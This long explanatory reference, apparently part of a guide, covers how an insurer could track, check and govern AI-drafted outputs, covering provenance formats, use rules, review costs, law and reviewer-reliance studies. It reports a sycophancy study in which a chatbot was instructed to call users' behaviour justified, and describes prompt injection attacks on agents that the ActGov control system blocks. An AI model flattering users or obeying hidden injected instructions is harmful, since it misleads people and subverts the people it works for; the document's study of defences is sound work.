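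Suppose a model writes lines 42 to 67 of the insurer's payment program, and a developer later adds three lines at the top of the file. The model's code is now on lines 45 to 70, but the record still lists 42 to 67. To find out who wrote line 69, the insurer uses *git blame*, a command that finds the commit that last changed a line. In that commit, line 69 was line 66, which the commit's record attributes to the model. The software has to look up 66 because 69 is outside the recorded range.

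Editing causes more trouble, because even if the developer only changes the indentation of that line, git blame points to the developer's commit and the search misses the model's record. The digest can find code that has moved unchanged, but not code that has been reformatted. The sample digests also use murmur3, a fast hash function not designed to resist forgery, so they help to locate code but don't prove that nobody altered it.

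Rebasing, a common operation, recreates commits on top of newer work and gives them new IDs, so a record can point to a commit that is no longer in the project's main history. Cursor leaves implementers of the format to solve this problem and decide where to store the records. Jujutsu, a version control system, avoids outdated references by using change IDs that stay the same after a rebase.

In April, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), a consultancy's short assessment, reported early interest from teams. In November the format was still at version 0.1.0. Its rules allow only two-part version numbers, such as "1.0", so a strict checker would reject the specification's own "minimal valid" record, which gives "0.1.0". The format has no field for a policy profile, although the insurer could put the profile's identifier in the free-form metadata.

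### The AI label in health records

Suppose the insurer's travel business receives a hospital record in FHIR, a widely used health data exchange format from the standards body HL7. FHIR divides a record into *resources*, such as one laboratory result or one care plan. HL7's draft guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, provides for a short label and a longer description of what the AI did.

The label is the code `AIAST`, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted", in a field near the top of the resource. The draft requires it whenever AI produced or changed any part of the resource. Software can also mark the individual elements. In HL7's example, a diagnostic report has the label on its conclusion, a bloodstream infection, so a doctor can see that the AI supplied the interpretation. The code doesn't identify the model or show whether a clinician reviewed the result.

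Those details go in a separate Provenance resource, which is optional. It can record:

- the resources or elements that the AI produced or changed, and when;
- the AI system, with its manufacturer and version;
- the person who verified the result;
- the prompts, including the system prompt, and the patient data the AI received;
- a model card, which is a document describing the model and its training data.

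The insurer can search for Provenance resources that refer to a particular laboratory result. If it finds none, it can't conclude that a person wrote the result, and the draft forbids software from doing so. Only the `AIAST` label must always be present.

Provenance can include the system prompt, so it comes closer to a policy profile than the kernel's line or Agent Trace does. An earlier draft from HL7 also suggested listing guardrails (automated checks on the AI's results) as additional devices. But neither draft has a single field for the whole profile, or fields for filter thresholds or access tiers.

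In the July 2026 draft, `AIAST` on a resource meant that AI had produced or changed all of it, and the guide didn't require labels because they "may have adverse effects" in some uses. By September, the label was compulsory and meant that AI had affected at least part of the resource. An insurer that receives a labelled record needs to know which draft the hospital's software followed, but both drafts had the version name "1.0.0-current".

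| | Kernel's `Assisted-by` line | Agent Trace | HL7's `AIAST` label | HL7's Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Only in the older form | Optional | No | Optional |
| Smallest part it can cover | One commit | One line | One element | One element |
| Who checked the work | On the separate sign-off line | No | No | Optional |
| Prompts | No | Optional link | No | Optional |
| Policy profile | No | No dedicated field | No | No dedicated field |

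### Combining checked and unchecked material

HL7's label applies to a whole resource if AI wrote any element of it. The insurer can treat checking in a similar way by giving a combined document the status of its least-checked part. Only a new check can then raise that status.

Suppose the insurer uses a scale on which 0 means that nobody has checked the material, 1 means that its human author vouches for it, and 2 means that someone has compared it with the original documents. After correcting the burst-pipe payment, a claims handler assembles a short report for the insurer's lawyers:

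| Part of the report | Check so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sum owed, £3,700 | A colleague compared it with the invoice and the policy | 2 |
| A model's summary of the plumber's report | None | 0 |
| The handler's paragraph on why the first letter was wrong | The handler vouches for it | 1 |

The status of the report is min(2, 0, 1) = 0. If a colleague checks the summary against the plumber's report and corrects it, the summary's status rises to 2 and the report's rises to min(2, 2, 1) = 1. The report reaches 2 only when somebody also checks the handler's paragraph against the records. Being written by a person isn't enough to give the paragraph a 2, because the handler can misread a policy too.

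The insurer should store each check with a digest of the text it covered, so its software detects any later edit. An edited summary goes back to 0, or to 1 if the editor vouches for the new wording.

A report's status can be no higher than the lowest status among its parts, and it may need to be lower because combining correct parts can create new mistakes. For example, the colleague confirmed £3,700 as the sum owed, but the report might wrongly give it as the cost of the repair, which was £4,200. When a model joins the parts, its linking sentences are new output and start at status 0, so the report does too.

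### When nearly everything ends up unchecked

Applied strictly, the rule soon gives almost every document a 0. Suppose one source in ten is unchecked and each report draws on ten sources at random. The chance that a report includes at least one unchecked source is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If a yearly review draws on ten such reports with no sources in common, the chance is 1 − 0.9^100, or more than 99.99%. Real reports share sources, so the label would spread more slowly, but staff would still see "unchecked" on most of what they read and would probably start to ignore the label.

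The best remedy is to keep a label on each part. The lawyers can then see that the sum in the report is at 2 and the summary is at 0, so they know which paragraph to check. A document with 40 parts might have the heading "1 of 40 parts unchecked: summary of plumber's report", which is far more useful than a 0 on the front page. Agent Trace's line ranges and HL7's element labels can already record AI involvement part by part, but neither format has a scale for checks.

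The insurer should also record what each part depends on. A model may have had twenty documents available when it calculated a payment, but if the payment program can recalculate the sum from the invoice and the policy alone, the other eighteen needn't lower the sum's status. It is much harder to tell which of the twenty documents affected a sentence of free text, so the cautious course is to treat the sentence as depending on all of them.

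Checking the most widely used sources first saves a lot of work. If 400 letters use the same unchecked explanation of the excess, one check can remove that reason for a 0 from all of them. A policy of checking anything before its second use would have much the same effect.

Recording AI involvement separately from checking also helps. If a model corrects the spelling in the handler's paragraph, HL7's rule would permanently label the paragraph as AI-influenced. A colleague can still compare the corrected version with the records and raise its checking status to 2.

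All of these measures fail if people remove the label. A handler in a hurry can retype the model's summary as their own, which turns a 0 into a 1 without anybody reading the plumber's report. Kicinski's complaint about inexperienced kernel developers suggests that people who do this will often be those whose work most needs checking. The insurer can catch word-for-word copies by comparing sentence digests with its stored outputs, but this would miss a light paraphrase. Unlabelled text should therefore start at 0, whoever's name is on it.

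## Deciding what an output may be used for

A claims handler can safely read an unchecked summary next to the plumber's report, but the payment program shouldn't send money based on that summary. The checking status is the same in both cases, so the insurer also needs a use rule. Based on the output's record, its checks and the proposed action, the rule allows the action, holds it for review, or refuses it.

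### The rule as a procedure

Suppose the payment program has the burst-pipe draft and is about to send £4,200. The insurer's software could take these steps:

1. Find the output record and recalculate the digest of the draft. If it doesn't match, someone changed the text, and the software looks for a record of the edit.
2. Compare the serving model with the versions the insurer has tested on its 2,000 old claims.
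3. Compare the policy profile with the one in force during that test. The identifier for the insurer's own settings has to match exactly. For the provider's filters, the software can only look for an announced change since the test.
4. Look up the checks the draft has passed, and confirm that they covered this exact text.
5. Look up how much harm the action could do and whether the insurer could reverse it.

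The results might be:

| What the software finds | Show to a handler | Promise or pay up to £1,000 | Promise or pay more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model and profile; a colleague compared the draft with the policy | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Tested model and profile; no human check | Allow | Allow | Hold |
| Untested model or profile | Allow with a warning | Hold | Hold |
| No record | Allow with a warning | Hold | Refuse |
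| Text doesn't match its record, and nobody logged an edit | Allow with a warning | Refuse | Refuse |

The burst-pipe draft falls in the second row, so the software would have held the £4,200 for a person to look at.

A record can be missing because the logging program failed briefly, because a handler pasted in text from a chat website, or because somebody deleted it. The software can't distinguish these cases, so it should never treat a missing record as a pass. If a draft is refused, the insurer can still consider the claim by having a tested model write a new draft with a complete record, or by having a handler decide the claim from the invoice and the policy. A held draft needs a named reviewer and a deadline so that the policyholder isn't left waiting.

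### Which parts of a payment a model may supply

A payment has several parts, such as the account number, the amount and the reference, and the insurer may trust a model with some of them but not others. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes before the action takes effect. The program sorts each part of the action, called an *argument*, by origin: directly from the user, a trusted file, the context of the task, untrusted outside content, the model itself, or unknown.

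A rule that checks where each argument came from can permit payments in general but block one whose account number came from a stranger's email. One ActGov rule requires a person to approve any argument the model generated, unless it is classed as "soft". Another blocks a travel booking if the model made up the item being booked instead of taking it from a catalogue. At the insurer, the account number would pass because it came from the policy file, but the £4,200 figure would need approval because the model generated it.

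An ordinary program makes the final decision, but a language model classifies some of the information it uses. Before the rules go live, a solver searches for any combination of recorded facts that the rules would allow but a safety requirement forbids. The solver can find a gap in the rules but not a classification mistake. If the language model classifies a fraudster's account number as the user's own, the program will apply correct rules to a false fact.

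The researchers tested ActGov against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. On a benchmark called AgentDyn, attacks succeeded 3.6% to 11.1% of the time against four undefended models, and at most 0.7% of the time with ActGov. On an older benchmark, AgentDojo, ActGov stopped every attack.

ActGov also stopped some legitimate work. On AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 76.7% of ordinary tasks without ActGov and 60% with it, although Qwen3.6-flash stayed at 66.7%. When the researchers applied rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10% of its tasks. An insurer therefore probably couldn't adopt another company's rules unchanged. The tests also didn't cover honest mistakes like the missing excess, or outputs from the wrong model. The rules could also depend on which model served the output, but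 Zhang and colleagues didn't try this.

### More authority, more evidence

Outside software raises a similar problem, since a company may let a plug-in run on a test machine but not near its passwords. Brandes (2026), in *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, proposes scoring the *authority* a piece of software receives from 0 to 3, then scoring three kinds of control on the same scale. *Identity* is how exactly the company knows what it is admitting. *Ingress* is how well it controls the way in. *Revocation* is how quickly and completely it can withdraw the software later. The company may admit the software directly only if

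min(identity, ingress, revocation) ≥ authority

Brandes wrote the rule for software, not for model outputs, but the insurer could borrow it:

| | Handler reads the draft | Program pays on the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 1 | 3 |
| Identity: the reply names an exact version | 2 | 2 |
| Ingress: drafts arrive only through the insurer's own gateway | 3 | 3 |
| Revocation: staff find and correct letters by hand | 1 | 1 |
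| Lowest control score | 1 | 1 |
| Result | Sufficient | Two levels short |

The rule uses the lowest score because a strong control can't make up for a weak one. For example, an excellent gateway doesn't help the insurer find last month's bad letters.

The insurer can close the gap by improving its weakest control or by reducing the program's authority. Improving revocation has a limited effect on payments, because the insurer can ask a policyholder to return £500 but can't take it back itself. It would be easier to reduce the program's authority by having it prepare the payment and a handler release it.

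Brandes works through eight examples. One is a plug-in that runs during software builds, has access to secrets, and has a version label that can be moved to different code. It scores 3 for authority and 1 for each control, so it fails. A signed plug-in for managing cloud servers scores 2 for authority and at least 2 for everything else, so it passes. These examples are illustrations, and the study to test the scores with independent scorers has been designed but not run. The scores also don't measure whether the software does its job well. A draft with a 3 for every control could still omit the excess, so the insurer would need to check the draft as well as apply this rule.

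### Yes, no or undecided

When a program must answer yes or no, its doubtful cases look the same as the others. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a small language model to answer YES, NO or TBD ("to be decided"). The training data included examples labelled TBD, so the model learned to recognize insufficient evidence. The operator can also set a minimum probability for each answer, and a case that meets none of these minimums becomes TBD.

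Suppose such a model gives the burst-pipe payment probabilities of 0.74 for YES, 0.06 for NO and 0.20 for TBD. With a threshold of 0.70 for every answer, the result is YES. If the insurer raises the threshold to 0.80, the same probabilities lead to TBD and a person decides. The model version is the same in both cases, so recording it alone wouldn't account for the difference. Chandrasekaran's record therefore includes the input's identifier, the model version, the three probabilities, the threshold and the final answer. Before adopting a stricter threshold, the insurer could also use these records to work out how many of September's payments it would have held.

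The model gave the right answer on 82.6% of 44,597 test cases. The most troubling mistakes were in the 14,064 cases where the right answer was TBD. The model answered YES to 1,729 of them and NO to 1,143, so in about 20% of these cases it made a firm decision without enough evidence. Its average confidence in the mistaken YES answers was 0.74, so a confidence threshold of 0.70 would probably have let many of them through.

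The cases were mostly pairs of sentences from public datasets, not business decisions. For example, one sentence might say that a manager approved one new project and the other that the manager approved all of them, which the first doesn't establish. The model accepts at most 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, which is far too little for a household policy. Chandrasekaran doesn't claim that the accuracy carries over to other fields. The insurer could copy the three answers and the versioned thresholds, but it would have to train and test its own model on insurance claims.

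### When a review pays for itself

The insurer still has to decide which drafts to hold. Suppose a share e of drafts contain an error, each error costs L, a review costs c, and a reviewer catches a share d of the errors. On average, reviewing one draft saves e × d × L, so review pays when

e > c / (d × L)

If an error costs £5,000, a review costs £40 and reviewers catch 70% of errors, review saves more than it costs when the error rate is above 40 / (0.7 × 5,000), or about 1.1%. If 2% of 1,000 drafts contain errors, reviewers catch 14 of the 20, which saves £70,000 for £40,000 of work. If 1% contain errors, they catch 7 of the 10, which saves £35,000 for the same £40,000.

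The threshold depends heavily on the loss:

| Cost of one error | Review pays above an error rate of |
|---|---|
| £500 | 11.4% |
| £1,000 | 5.7% |
| £5,000 | 1.1% |
| £20,000 | 0.3% |

The £500 excess is in the first row, so having a person read every draft just to catch mistakes of that size would usually cost more than it saved. Having the payment program look up the excess and subtract it would be much cheaper. An automatic check costs almost nothing per claim, so it is worth running even when errors are rare.

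The cost of an error should include harm to the policyholder. Wrongly refusing a £4,200 claim saves the insurer money at first, so a formula that counted only the insurer's losses would assign no value to catching the error.

An average error rate can mislead too. If the model gets 0.2% of simple claims and 5% of complicated ones wrong, and one claim in six is complicated, the overall error rate is 1%. At £5,000 an error, review would not seem worthwhile based on the overall rate, but it clearly is for the complicated claims.

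The error rate is an estimate. If the insurer found 20 errors in its 2,000 old claims, its best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%, a range that includes the 1.1% threshold. When the estimate is this close to the threshold, review roughly breaks even, and the insurer could review a random sample to get a better estimate. The formula also assumes that a caught error costs nothing more and that reviewers never spoil a correct draft. The share of errors that reviewers catch is the hardest number to know, and the next section covers the evidence on it.

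### Expiry and re-validation

An error rate measured on one model version and policy profile shouldn't authorise payments indefinitely. The insurer's approval should lapse when:

- a reply names a serving model that isn't on the tested list;
- the insurer changes its own instructions, tools or filters;
- the provider announces a new filter or a fix;
- the insurer starts sending a new kind of claim;
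- a fixed period, such as 90 days, has passed.

The fixed period is meant to catch changes that nobody announces. The insurer could also suspend the approval when a statistical monitor like the one described earlier raises an alarm.

Re-validation means running the tests again on the new version or profile. It can begin with fewer than 2,000 claims. If the true error rate were 1.1% or more, the new version would have at most a 5% chance of getting 280 randomly chosen old claims all right. A perfect result on such a sample would therefore be good evidence that the version is below the review threshold for £5,000 errors. If the test finds even one error, the insurer needs more claims to reach the same conclusion. The sample may also contain very few rare claims, so the insurer should add some deliberately and count them separately.

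The insurer can use a new version while still testing it, as long as it limits what the version may do. For the first few days, the version might write drafts that nobody uses. Handlers might then see the drafts, and the payment program might later act on those for small amounts. This takes time, and DeepSeek planned to give its customers four days before it redirected V4 Pro. Bouzoukas's checklist on the CLS Blue Sky Blog covers how the supplier announces changes, what counts as an emergency change, who signs off the tests, what triggers a freeze, and how long a return to the old version takes. It also includes a fallback for when the supplier is unavailable, which for the insurer could be handlers deciding claims without a model.

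Approvals of single drafts should expire as well. A colleague might approve the burst-pipe draft on 24 September, and the plumber might then send a corrected invoice on the 28th. The draft hasn't changed, so its digest still matches, but the amount is out of date. Before paying, the software should confirm that the claim file still contains the same invoice and policy the draft relied on.

### Recalling 300 letters

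Suppose the insurer sent 10,000 letters in September and requested Claude Fable 5 for every one. A classifier blocked 300 of the requests, and a fallback model that the insurer had never tested wrote those letters instead. In October the insurer notices and wants to recall those 300 letters.

| | Log of requested models | Log of serving models |
|---|---|---|
| What the log contains | 10,000 entries for Fable 5 | 9,700 for Fable 5 and 300 for the fallback |
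| Affected letters it identifies | 0 | 300 |
| Cost of checking them all at £40 each | £400,000, because any letter could be affected | £12,000 |

With the first log, the insurer has to recheck everything or accept the risk. It would score 0 for revocation on Brandes's scale, which means it can't reliably find where it used something.

Before checking any letters, the insurer should stop its software from accepting the fallback's drafts, or the list will keep growing. It can then sort the 300 letters by how far along they are. It can hold any that haven't been posted, and pause the payment if a letter has gone out but the money hasn't. If it has already paid, it has to compare the payment with the policy. It should also follow the links in its records to anything that used these letters as a source, such as a monthly total.

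If the fallback's error rate was 4%, about 12 of the 300 letters on the list contain a mistake. Writing to all 300 policyholders at once would needlessly alarm about 288 of them, so the insurer could reasonably check the letters first and contact only the people whose result changes. If the letters gave medical advice or urgent safety instructions, waiting could do more harm than a false alarm, and the insurer should warn everyone straight away.

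After sending a letter, the insurer can still send a correction and mark the old letter as withdrawn in its log. People who received copies are harder to reach. The builder in the earlier example got two sentences by email, and the insurer doesn't know that. If the email had included the record number, the builder could have looked up whether the letter was still valid, assuming the insurer let outsiders do so.

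Bouzoukas's one-day test, from the beginning of this reference, sets a demanding standard for a recall because it requires management to show with evidence who was affected. An insurer with the second log could probably produce its list of 300 in minutes. Bouzoukas advises companies that fail the test to treat the product as not ready for launch.

### When people work around the rules

Strict rules can stop useful work and drive people to tools that keep no records. If the insurer handles 1,000 claims a day and its rule holds 30% of them for review, reviewers have 300 drafts to read. At ten minutes each, that takes 50 hours a day, or about seven full-time staff. With four reviewers, the queue would grow by more than 130 drafts a day. Managers would soon be tempted to raise the limits, and a handler with an angry policyholder on the phone might paste the claim into a chat website. The insurer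 would then be relying on text from an unknown model with no record, which is worse than relying on the draft it held.

The evidence for this is partly indirect. ActGov's lost tasks show that rules can block legitimate work. Brandes discusses programmers' common habit of installing software by running a script straight from a website, which fails the custody rule on almost every count but persists where nobody enforces a rule. Brandes also notes that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes ways to detect AI tool servers that staff use without permission. Neither example shows how often stricter rules push people into workarounds.

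The insurer can account for some of this in the formula by including the cost of the delay in the cost of a review. If waiting costs the policyholder £60 on top of the reviewer's £40, the threshold for £5,000 errors rises from 1.1% to 2.9%, and the insurer should hold fewer drafts. Letting handlers read nearly everything also helps, since it gives them less reason to use another tool. For urgent cases, the insurer can allow exceptions that have a named approver and an end date.

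The insurer should also count how many drafts it holds and how many of those the reviewers change. If they change 2 in 1,000, the rule is probably holding too many, unless the reviewers are missing errors. The objection is a good one against holding every draft whatever the stakes, but much weaker against holding a £20,000 payment from an untested model, where one mistake costs as much as 500 reviews.

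### Human oversight in EU law

Some limits on reliance come from law or regulators. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

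Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every output, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A use rule that holds large payments and lets small ones through could therefore be compatible with the article, if handlers can still reverse the small ones. Even with an override button, a handler has little real authority to use it if they must clear 300 drafts a day and get into trouble for disagreeing with the model.

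The duties start on the same postponed dates as the Act's logging duties, and they probably wouldn't cover decisions on burst pipes either.

### US guidance for banks

US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models in April 2026. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), banks generally validate a model before its first use. If a bank urgently needs to use a model sooner, sound practice is to tell the people affected about its limitations and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely. A bank that extends a model to a new purpose should consider further analysis of that purpose. The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers, even when the supplier keeps the code and data secret.

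This closely matches the procedure above, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them under its own risk management. The guidance covers a statistical model that scores a loan application, but not a language model that drafts the decision from that score. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another of the regulators, says the regulators plan to ask for public input on model risk, including generative and agentic AI.

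The guidance is also not binding. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

### Model outputs as evidence in US courts

Suppose the insurer also sells policies in the United States, and a dispute over one reaches a federal court. If the question is what the insurer promised, its lawyers only have to show that the letter is the one it sent. If they want to use a model's opinion that the pipe burst from frost, not wear, the court also has to consider whether the model's method is reliable.

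Under the existing Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate the result of a process or system by describing the process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. The standard is low, since the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept the point. Rule 702 sets a higher standard for expert witnesses, but it doesn't clearly apply when a party submits a computer's opinion without an expert.

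Proposed Rule 707 would fill that gap. Under the draft that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised in May, a party offering such an opinion would have to show that it rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The party would ordinarily need an expert to show this, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The other side would also have to receive reasonable notice.

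Under the draft's explanatory note, good records would be more valuable because courts would consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. Courts would also consider whether anyone had validated the process in conditions similar to the case. An insurer would struggle to show this if it had tested Fable 5 on household claims but its opinion about the pipe came from an untested fallback. According to the note, evidence that meets Rule 702 or 707 automatically meets Rule 901(b)(9), but meeting Rule 901(b)(9) isn't enough for a court to admit the evidence.

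Rule 707 isn't in force and may never be. The committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports two hearings and more than 70 written comments on the original version. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and the revised draft refers to artificial intelligence instead. Some argued that the rule addresses a problem courts don't yet have, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases.

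The committee recommended no action in May. The law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in June the committee above that one sent the rule back for more study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) listed a meeting with technical experts for 15 October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

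Rule 901(b)(9) could change too. The essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 to assess what repealing the rule would do. One criticism of the rule is that its wording confuses authenticity with reliability, but according to a memo to the committee, repeal could make it harder to authenticate simple machine records. The rule still applies, and the insurer's lawyers would use the output record to describe the system that produced the letter.

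## Whether reviewers and checking tools catch the errors

The calculation used to decide which drafts to hold assumed that reviewers catch 70% of the errors. If they catch only 35%, the error rate above which review pays for itself rises from 1.1% to 2.3% for drafts where an error costs £5,000. The use rule also assumes that handlers who see a warning will read the draft more carefully. Researchers have tested both assumptions, though mostly outside insurance.

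A useful experiment has to measure both how often people follow a model when it is right and how often they reject it when it is wrong. If a warning made handlers distrust every draft, they would catch more errors but also throw out a lot of good work.

### Warnings and labels

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Participants saw no label or one of three banners. The mildest said only that the chatbot was AI, the next added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

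The mildest banner had no detectable effect on any outcome the researchers measured. The two stronger banners lowered trust in the chatbot by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and had no detectable effect on how sure participants were that they had been in the right or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. A small benefit is still possible. For the strongest banner, the 95% confidence interval includes a drop of up to 0.20 standard deviations in participants' belief that they had been in the right, and the researchers had decided in advance that anything above 0.15 would matter.

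The evidence on factual errors is similar, although people may find flattery harder to discount than a wrong sum, and have no document to check when the advice is about a quarrel with a friend. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people use AI answers that may be wrong. General warnings, which are among the easiest measures for an organisation to add, had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

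More specific information looks more promising. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. When researchers matched a model's explanations to its actual confidence, users' confidence came closer to the model's accuracy. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make the answer feel complete.

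A banner that says "AI draft, may contain errors" will therefore probably do little to help the insurer. A targeted warning, such as "This model sometimes misses the excess, so check page 1 of the policy", is more likely to help. The evidence for targeted warnings is still limited, and few of the studies recorded whether people checked anything.

### Following the model more, or judging it better

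*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports what people did with right and wrong advice separately. The AI adviser in the experiment was right in 75% of trials. These are the results for two of the interfaces:

| | One interface | Another interface |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Handled the advice correctly overall | about 62% | about 67% |

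With the second interface, participants followed the AI more often but were no better at telling good advice from bad. The overall result improved because most of the advice was right. A company that measured only the overall result would have chosen the second interface without noticing that its staff missed more errors with it.

When errors are rare, the two interfaces differ mainly in how many correct drafts reviewers reject. Suppose 10 of the insurer's 1,000 drafts are wrong and its reviewers behave like these participants. They would catch about four errors with either interface, but reject 319 correct drafts with the first and 224 with the second. Reviewers who can open the policy should do much better.

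AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this even when the advice was wrong and participants earned money for accuracy. People were more willing to withhold judgement when the stakes were higher, with or without AI advice. Reluctance to admit uncertainty is a problem for a use rule that depends on reviewers to say when a file doesn't contain enough information to decide. The insurer could ask reviewers to write down the sum owed before they open the draft, though it would have to test whether that helps.

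### Trials with doctors

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone. After each question, they saw an answer from an AI assistant called CORA and the sources it cited, judged whether those sources supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

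What they did depended heavily on whether they thought the sources backed CORA up:

| | Physician judged that a source supported CORA | Physician judged that none did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: reached the right answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Trusting the sources was sensible on average, since CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

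The experiment doesn't show that the citations caused this, because every physician saw citations. A physician who already found the wrong answer persuasive may have been more inclined to read a source as supporting it. The numbers in the bottom row are also small.

A randomised trial gives firmer evidence that bad advice harms decisions. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions containing deliberate, serious errors. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Part of the gap may be due to the correct advice helping the first group, since the trial had no group without advice. Even so, the course did not fully protect the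 physicians from the effects of bad advice.

Experience helps reviewers catch errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

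Other trials are more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists worked both with and without an AI system. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, and the researchers counted 12 cases of harm from adopting an AI error. Those 12 cases are 0.2% of the assisted observations but 10% of the wrong predictions. Harm was rare largely because the system was right nearly 98% of the time, so the 0.2% rate is weak evidence of how well pathologists would catch the errors of a less accurate system.

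In another trial, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the responses from an assistant called AMIE. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, doctors overseeing AMIE usually identified its hallucinations, and pairing the two led to fewer errors overall. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' reports, so it would leave out any hallucinations they missed.

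Because these results vary so much, the insurer can't use a catch rate from medicine. It could measure its own by planting 50 drafts with known errors among a month's reviews, after making sure the payment program can't act on them. If reviewers correct 35 of the 50, the best estimate is 70%, although the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 82%.

### Review when the workload doubles

A catch rate measured in a quiet month may overstate the share of errors caught in a busy one. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before the changes are added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from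 January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer grew to 2.09 times its earlier level. The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

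The company handled 310 pull requests for every 100 it had handled before. The number with a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, while the number without one rose from 61 to about 245. A reviewer who approves a pull request without commenting may have read every line, but leaves no evidence of it.

The company's usual quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat. Most of the extra work therefore went into the product instead of waiting in a queue. But the merge rate doesn't establish that the work was good, because the test for merging had changed and more lenient review can also produce a high rate.

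Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are better evidence because they happen after the merge. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly, so a sudden collapse in quality is unlikely. But He et al. estimate that the number of reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4, while pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8. At those rates, a team that had 20 reverts among 1,000 pull requests would now have 28 among 1,800. The share would drop from 2% to about 1.6%, even though the team would be undoing eight more changes.

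A count of reverts also includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. It leaves out security holes that nobody has found, and code that works but that nobody understands well enough to repair.

Pull requests at the company that were labelled as written by AI were about as likely as others to get a human review, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. Reviewers seem to have paid less attention to all work, whether or not AI wrote it, because there was so much more of it.

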